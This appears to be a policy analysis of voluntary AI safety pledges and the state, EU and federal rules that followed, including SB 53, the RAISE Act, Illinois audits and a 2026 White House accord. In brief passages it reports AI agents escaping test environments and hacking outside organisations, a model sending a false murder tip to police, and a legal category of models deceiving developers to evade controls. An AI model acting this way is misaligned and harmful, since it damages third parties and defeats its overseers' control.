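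Companies may not keep even the clear promises in their frameworks. xAI said it would share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on them. In tests of hacking ability, Grok 4 exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, did not include those thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, had seven experts grade nine companies on their broader conduct, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are informed opinions rather than measurements, because each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence. Mistral objected that the method did not suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.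 Mistral was also one of four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey.

### Promises that companies weakened

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify the authorities.

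One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The company dropped that figure from the next version of its framework, which also allowed it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little to the risk from competitors' models. The Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with extending the framework to more kinds of risk, including manipulation. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at either company, although both had promised in Seoul to explain such changes.

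Safety pledges that limit risk relative to competitors' models can weaken safety across the industry even if every company keeps them. Suppose each developer promises not to release a model more than 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If that model has a risk of 100, the first developer may release one at 110, the second at 121 and the third at 133. Risk has then risen by a third, although all three developers kept their promises.

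Anthropic, which had the highest-rated framework, made the best-known retreat from a safety commitment. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In another statement, which Firstpost reported, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

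The new version replaces the pause with more disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Stelling and colleagues contrasted Anthropic's extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes at other companies. Anthropic therefore kept the Seoul promise to give reasons. It is less clear whether it kept the promise not to develop or deploy a model above its risk threshold, because the Seoul text makes no exception for competition but lets companies define the threshold.

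The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks in general. The institute told Anthropic to reverse its decision. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

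Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a case for what to do in 2026, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals ignore it. It is a weaker defence of having made the promise, because competition was foreseeable in 2023 and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anyone who opposed a law because Anthropic had promised to restrain itself was relying on a commitment that the company later dropped under pressure.

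The lack of regulation is an awkward excuse for the industry as a whole to give for abandoning its pledges, because those pledges may have reduced demand for a law. Nobody has shown that this happened with the pause pledge, and Anthropic had supported some legislation by then. Still, the public could end up with neither the pledge nor the law. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

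### Trial runs or the appearance of action

Wildeford makes the best case for voluntary commitments, arguing that legislators regulating an unfamiliar technology need evidence that a practice works before they make it compulsory, and that pledges provide it. Airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations before US regulators built on them. Pledges may also matter in court without a new law, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A practice that most developers adopt can therefore become the standard for judging the rest.

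Critics argue that pledges give an impression of action that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues warn that a company can make a public commitment and appear to be doing a great deal while changing nothing. Grant Fergusson of the privacy group EPIC told Transformer that companies had assembled the "trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. He noted that even when a company says it has red-teamed a model thoroughly, outsiders don't know what it tested for or what it found.

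Wildeford accepts much of this criticism. He cites Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025. He also describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by being less careful than the others. He concludes that pledges are useful for a while but will probably have to become law.

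The record supports Wildeford on practices that are easy to adopt and visible to outsiders. Companies have shown that they can mark images and publish frameworks, and legislators can use that experience. The pause pledge also showed that a company will not necessarily keep a promise that would let its rivals get ahead, but this is an argument for a law that binds them all. Companies keep other conduct private, such as weight security and the thoroughness of testing. The sceptics are right that the pledges have produced little evidence either way on that conduct, so legislators cannot learn from it.

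### Whether later pledges fixed the faults

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them and allow the public to verify them. The Seoul text was more precise because it set a deadline and stated that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, though it didn't specify who should be able to do this. But the signatories also reaffirmed the White House promises in almost the same words, and most of the frameworks they later wrote were vague about thresholds.

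Every Seoul signatory made the same promises, whether it built frontier models or mainly sold chips. The 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent were better tailored, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties that reflected the platforms each company runs.

Reporting improved least. The Seoul companies promised public transparency, but they may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, and the text sets no format or timetable for reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are still no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The voluntary framework that the White House discussed with companies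 in August 2026 was a step backwards because the public could not read it.

Some companies have gone further on their own. Anthropic has a web page that shows what it has done about each of its commitments, a practice Wang and colleagues recommend to other companies. OpenAI agreed in late 2026 to some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Evaluators working inside a company could check conduct that no public document reveals, if they are free to publish what they find. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined promised outside evaluators that freedom.

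Penalties have come from legislation, such as California's SB 53, which allows fines when a large developer violates its own framework. But a company may still rewrite a voluntary promise whenever it likes. Anthropic removed its pause commitment the same day it announced the change, and had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. If the company had promised six months' notice, legislators relying on the commitment would have had time to respond before it disappeared.

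## How voluntary commitments become legal duties

When California legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025, they found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This finding, stated in the bill itself, is unusually direct evidence of legislators writing a voluntary practice into law. They could use the companies' frameworks as a model, and they made the practice compulsory because of the gaps in it.

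At Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. California later made publishing a framework a legal duty but left the promise not to develop or deploy such models voluntary. An earlier bill would have required much more of the companies.

### What SB 1047 would have added

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required a written safety protocol, which several leading developers already had. Its other requirements went well beyond what companies had promised:

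- Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.
- They would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely.
- An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year from 2026.
- Operators of large computing clusters would have had to verify the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

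The penalties were also much larger. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He thought a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that the companies' commitments made a law unnecessary, so the veto is weak evidence that those commitments prevented the law.

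Newsom then turned to a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that Wiener may have taken the report as a go-ahead to put its findings into SB 53, which he did the following month. The new bill dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases and the customer checks. Legislators mentioned "due care" only in the preamble, observing that collective safety would depend partly on it.

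CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which sets out the bill's versions, shows that one draft would have required annual audits from 2030. Another provision would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators removed both before the final vote, and a developer must now describe how it "approaches" a list of topics. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. It was therefore not an industry draft, but the final version required little that the most open companies weren't already doing.

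### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a framework if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and its annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models that it runs only internally. The developer must also explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so the documents the law requires may come to include practices that companies adopt voluntarily in future.

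The company must then follow what it has published. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This enforceable duty is the main thing SB 53 adds to the Seoul promise. However, SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk a company may accept. A developer could publish a framework that lets it release a dangerous model, follow that framework and comply with the law.

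The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company could be fined for breaking a commitment to stop training under stated conditions, but almost certainly not for breaking a commitment to "consider" stopping. A company can also separate its legal duties from its voluntary policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the pledge to pause training from the voluntary policy.

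Two other provisions of SB 53 limit this problem. One bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which could cover claims about a voluntary policy as well as the compulsory one. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The other requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies had promised at Seoul to explain such changes but sometimes didn't. Even with this deadline, the public may not learn of a weaker rule until a month after the company starts using it.

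The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the framework duty, takes in almost $1.4 million a day. Bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer of an AI agent that broke into another company's website in 2026 without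 hurting anyone would have had to report the incident to California only if it fit this last category.

### New York copies the text, and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The RAISE Act's original version was stricter than SB 53. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that this version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done.

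Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that replaced much of its text with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The maximum fines fell by 90 percent. The amended act defines large developers by their revenue rather than their spending on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says this change reduced the number of companies with the heaviest duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word.

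New York kept or added some requirements of its own. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, which is harder to satisfy with generalities than California's wording. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers share the office's running costs and must file a statement with it every two years naming their owners.

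New York also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and its reporting period can start earlier. Suppose engineers have good reason on 1 March to believe an incident has occurred, and confirm it on 10 March. New York would require a report by 4 March. California's deadline would be 25 March if the state treats the confirmation as the discovery. All three state laws require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of finding that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

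Illinois followed with SB 315, which the Senate passed by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law's definitions and framework topics closely match California's, while its 72-hour deadline and fines match New York's. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028.

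| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
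| Who can read the framework | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Outside checks | Company describes its use of third parties | Company describes its use of third parties | Yearly independent audit | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

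The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audits will work. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though perhaps only on the company's premises and without taking notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

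New York had also passed an audit requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade groups opposed it. Bos testified for the trade group NetChoice that the requirement was impossible to meet on the proposed timetable (*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). TechNet complained that private auditors would make highly subjective decisions without national standards or certification, the Daily Herald reported. Later amendments clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include, partly in response to Anthropic, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

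As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, auditors only have to check whether a company has followed its own framework, not decide whether its model is safe. This weakens the objection about standards, because the task is closer to ordinary auditing than to the science of AI evaluation, which companies have often described as immature. The harder problem is that many frameworks are too vague for an auditor to check.

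New York's experience shows that writing existing practice into law can weaken regulation as well as create it. California's law, which stayed close to existing practice, gave New York a ready alternative to a stricter act that its legislature had already passed. Companies wanted matching state laws, which are cheaper to follow, and Governor Hochul could point to a law that the industry's home state had already enacted. But California's law also made the Illinois law easier to write, and legislators there put the effort they saved into adding audits. The audits might not have passed so easily if the rest of the bill had been unfamiliar.

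### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. It leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the legal duties it explains either way. The European Commission published the final version of the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

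Companies that sign the safety chapter must produce much the same document as under the Seoul commitments. Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk, states which it will accept and explains what it will do if a model exceeds them. It then applies the framework to each model and reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these companies. The public gets less information than in California, because signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office sees more, however, including material that a company would redact from a public document.

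The code's incident rules are also broader than California's. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five, with no minimum number of casualties. They must report deaths within ten days and other serious harm within fifteen.

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. It also said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. The regulator in the American 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals had denied that volunteers would get lighter enforcement. The Commission openly offered something like lighter enforcement, though to companies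 promising to obey an existing law.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta later signed the separate code on marking AI-generated content, which was closer to tools the company already had.

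In August 2025 OpenAI, which had signed the EU's voluntary code, urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed that code or had a safety agreement with the relevant federal agency. The final text of SB 53 gives no credit for signing the EU code, but it allows the state to accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own rules on incident reports.

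Independent experts wrote the code with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the drafts became milder in some respects. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to address. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blamed industry influence and complained that model developers had separate workshops with the drafters. This privileged access is a plausible cause, but the drafters also had to stay within the Act, so it is unclear which changes the companies obtained.

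Google and Meta objected to compulsory outside testing, but the final code requires independent evaluators. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could become less useful if the Illinois audits increase demand for such evaluators.

The legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU system could weaken limits on AI agents by giving developers freedom and a role in setting standards. But they also find that the voluntary code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself gives relatively little attention. On misuse, at least, the code gives companies more precise duties than the Act it supplements.

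### When a broken promise is deceptive

A company's promise can also become legally enforceable without a new AI law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarises the test for deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A statement is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

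Few American websites had to have a privacy policy in the 1990s, but once a company published one, the FTC could treat a breach of it as deception. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's conduct and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in a 2011 settlement and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

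If an AI company advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one that nobody outside has tested, the FTC would have a fairly straightforward deception case. The statement was false, and a business choosing a chatbot for its customers might well have relied on it. The case would be much harder if the company had said only that it takes testing seriously, because nobody could prove that false. A company that pledged future conduct, meant to keep its promise and later announced a change of policy may not have deceived anyone, so deception law offers little help when a company openly drops a commitment.

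Regulators could also struggle to show that a false safety statement was material, meaning that it affected consumers' decisions. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday has probably never heard of the company's threshold for biological weapons. Safety claims in advertisements are therefore easier to enforce than promises to governments. Under SB 53, the state doesn't have to show that a false statement about catastrophic risk was material.

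The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, favours this use of existing law. In April 2026 he told legislators that the agency would act against deceptive AI claims but should not become an overarching AI regulator, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*. In August he said its AI enforcement had focused on companies that promised more in their marketing than their products delivered, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

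The FTC disclosed an inquiry into leading AI developers on 30 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations, and an Anthropic model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. It covered records of the incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, marketing materials. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

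The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies said with what they did. But by early November the FTC had not publicly identified any false statement or announced legal action against either company. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) stresses that an investigation is not an accusation. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid. If the FTC brought a case on that basis, the companies' safety promises might play no part in it.

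The inquiry shows that the FTC is willing to use its general powers to examine safety incidents at AI companies, but so far it has not established that a company broke the law or that a safety pledge is enforceable. The inquiry may still affect the companies' behaviour. Anthropic warned potential investors that it could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

Eight states went further on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, by filing separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that they allege, among other things, that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing. The states are seeking penalties and orders to stop misleading claims about safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI has defended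 its safeguards and said it will keep improving them, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

If the states win, they will have shown that a company can be liable for claiming it tested a product adequately, even where no law prescribes the tests. But OpenAI could comply with an order against misleading claims by making fewer claims. Deception law usually punishes a company only if it makes a promise and fails to keep it. The state frameworks, however, no longer let the largest developers stay silent about catastrophic risk.

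### Whether the new duties protect incumbents

Companies that help write practices that later become law may do so to keep competitors out. Ferguson, the US FTC chair, raised this suspicion in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Ferguson said companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption are seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, called the antitrust proposal the latest effort by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape AI regulation.

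The philosopher Thomas Metcalf warned of regulatory capture in AI safety in 2025, and *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains in economic terms how capture happens. A badly designed technology law may bring large benefits to a few established companies and spread its costs across everyone else. Those companies have good reason to lobby for the law, while hardly anyone has enough at stake to lobby against it. Regulators may also depend on the industry for expertise. Dickinson prefers general rules against fraud and other wrongs, which apply to every company and which no AI company wrote. The FTC's inquiry is roughly the kind of enforcement he favours.

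Applied to safety frameworks, the argument is that a law requiring documents, staff and outside testers would cost Anthropic and OpenAI little because they already have them, while a new company would have to acquire all three.

But the state laws exempt most newcomers. A company that uses fewer than 10^26 operations to train each of its models has no duties under them as a developer. One that trains a larger model but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic information about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a framework or an audit, and the civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

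The thresholds don't protect every competitor. Suppose a framework and an audit cost $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million, but 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. Relative to revenue, the burden is heaviest for a growing company starting to challenge the leaders. It could also vary among large companies, since a developer with a less thorough framework has more work to do than Anthropic or OpenAI, which had the two highest-scoring frameworks in 2025. These costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so they are unlikely to decide who can compete.

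The companies' lobbying record also fits poorly with the theory that incumbents want regulation to create high barriers. SB 1047 would have imposed audits, shutdown requirements and a legal duty of care, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. NetChoice and CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, fought the Illinois audits. This doesn't rule out a strategic motive, because companies may oppose a strict bill and still prefer a mild one that hurts their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic did support the Illinois audits, which their competitors would also have to pay for.

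The drafting history better supports a different kind of capture, in which companies use their influence to keep the rules mild. California dropped its audits and its demand for specific detail, and New York cut its fines by 90 percent. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois legislators were trying to establish a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. OpenAI also cited that aim when it testified for the bill, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. A single standard helps any developer, large or small, that operates in several states. But it also gives the largest companies an argument against stricter state proposals, which they can say depart from the standard.

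## The September 2026 White House accord and the contest over federal law

On 11 December 2025, before any state law on frontier AI had taken effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. It could not override a state law by itself, because federal pre-emption normally rests on a statute or on a rule that an agency makes under one. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was among those who made this point, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

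The administration also fought individual state bills. In February 2026 it told the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

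In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump therefore wanted a federal AI law, provided that it displaced state laws and placed few demands on developers. He held this position before the companies' accord with him in September, which counts against the claim that the accord stopped a stricter federal law.

### From the July hack to the September accord

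In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed their own incidents (Common Dreams, 2026). In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading developers to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

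Not all the companies that later signed the accord had spent September demanding binding federal oversight, although the newsletter aicentral writes that they had. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the danger. But Amodei had asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California safety bills.

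Trump invited the executives to lunch on 29 September. Afterwards he and six of them signed a 308-word document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The six were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which says each company should have four layers of control:

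- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
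- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord sets no deadlines or penalties. Its four layers don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model whose controls fail. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported that Trump, asked whether the accord was binding, said he thought it was "morally binding".

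It is unclear how much the companies had to change. According to aicentral, every signatory already had all four layers. But AP reported in October (via KSL) that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators, so at least the outside checks were incomplete. The accord may have sped up this work, although Amodei had been asking for outside evaluators before he signed.

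### Flexible rules or a free hand

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) is the best-argued defence of the accord. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes that companies can choose their auditors without waiting for the government to license any. An auditor who examines a company's procedures may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong, the audit reports could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thinks the promises have some legal force, because the FTC could act against a company that broke them.

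That last point is weaker than the others because a promise of "robust" controls is hard to prove false. Cato itself asks who would decide what counts as robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

Cato also worries that the accord lists the companies' duties but puts no limits on the government. Officials had already acted against a developer without a new AI law. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A statute would normally say when the government may do this and let a company appeal. Under the accord, a company in a dispute with the White House doesn't know what to expect, so even an industry that dislikes regulation has a reason to want a law.

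Critics mostly object that the companies are checking themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom, according to the AP article on KSL. He pointed out that developers now release new models within weeks of each other. The accord doesn't say how often audits should happen, and an annual audit could describe models that the company has already replaced.

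Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, compared the accord unfavourably with the Biden-era commitments, which had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. She's right about the text. Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, but the accord would yield perhaps half a dozen, and outsiders could check few of them. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, added that companies may pressure the evaluators they hire.

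### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

There are three plausible accounts of what the accord did to the chances of a federal safety law.

- **It forestalled a law.** If so, legislation should have had a real chance before 29 September. People who had been open to it should then have cited the accord as a reason to wait, and the bills should have stalled or become milder.
- **It was a step towards a law.** In that case the signatories should have supported binding versions of their promises, and later bills should have borrowed from the four layers.
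- **It changed nothing, because the administration already opposed a law.** Then the president and his allies should have said much the same before and after the lunch, and the bills should have carried on as they would have anyway.

The accord's text fits the second account best, but it is weaker evidence than what people did. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", and the text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That sentence gives no date, though, so a company that wanted to delay a law could also have agreed to it.

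### What Trump and Johnson had already decided

Trump's position barely changed. In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On the morning of the lunch he promised that the government would not limit the development of AI, and that afternoon he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He had rejected a law before the companies signed anything, so their signatures were not what turned him against one.

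Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, is a harder case because he had called for some oversight. On 13 September he said Congress should resist "jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). On 28 September he again rejected a moratorium, but said "we need some oversight" and transparency (The Business Times, *Trump’s AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance*). The next morning he said of the coming guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary". He thought the companies could see "the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to reassure investors and the public (Political Wire, 2026, *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’*, citing CNBC). After the lunch he promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

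Johnson's opposition to a strict law also came before the accord. But the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, and the accord let him say that the oversight he wanted now existed. That would have helped him refuse a vote if his own members had pressed for one. Some did want a vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that on 17 September the Republican Jay Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing on his frontier safety bill and thought a combined AI bill could reach the floor in December.

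The accord's modest terms also fit the economic theory of forestalling. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms need to offer little when a law is unlikely to pass. The president and the Speaker both opposed strict rules, so the threat of a strict law was weak in September, and the companies promised controls that most of them already largely had.

### Anthropic's draft bill

At least one signatory seems to have wanted more than to avoid a law. On 16 October, a few weeks after the accord, Politico revealed that Anthropic, which had signed it, had been circulating a draft bill among congressional offices. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular evaluation. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

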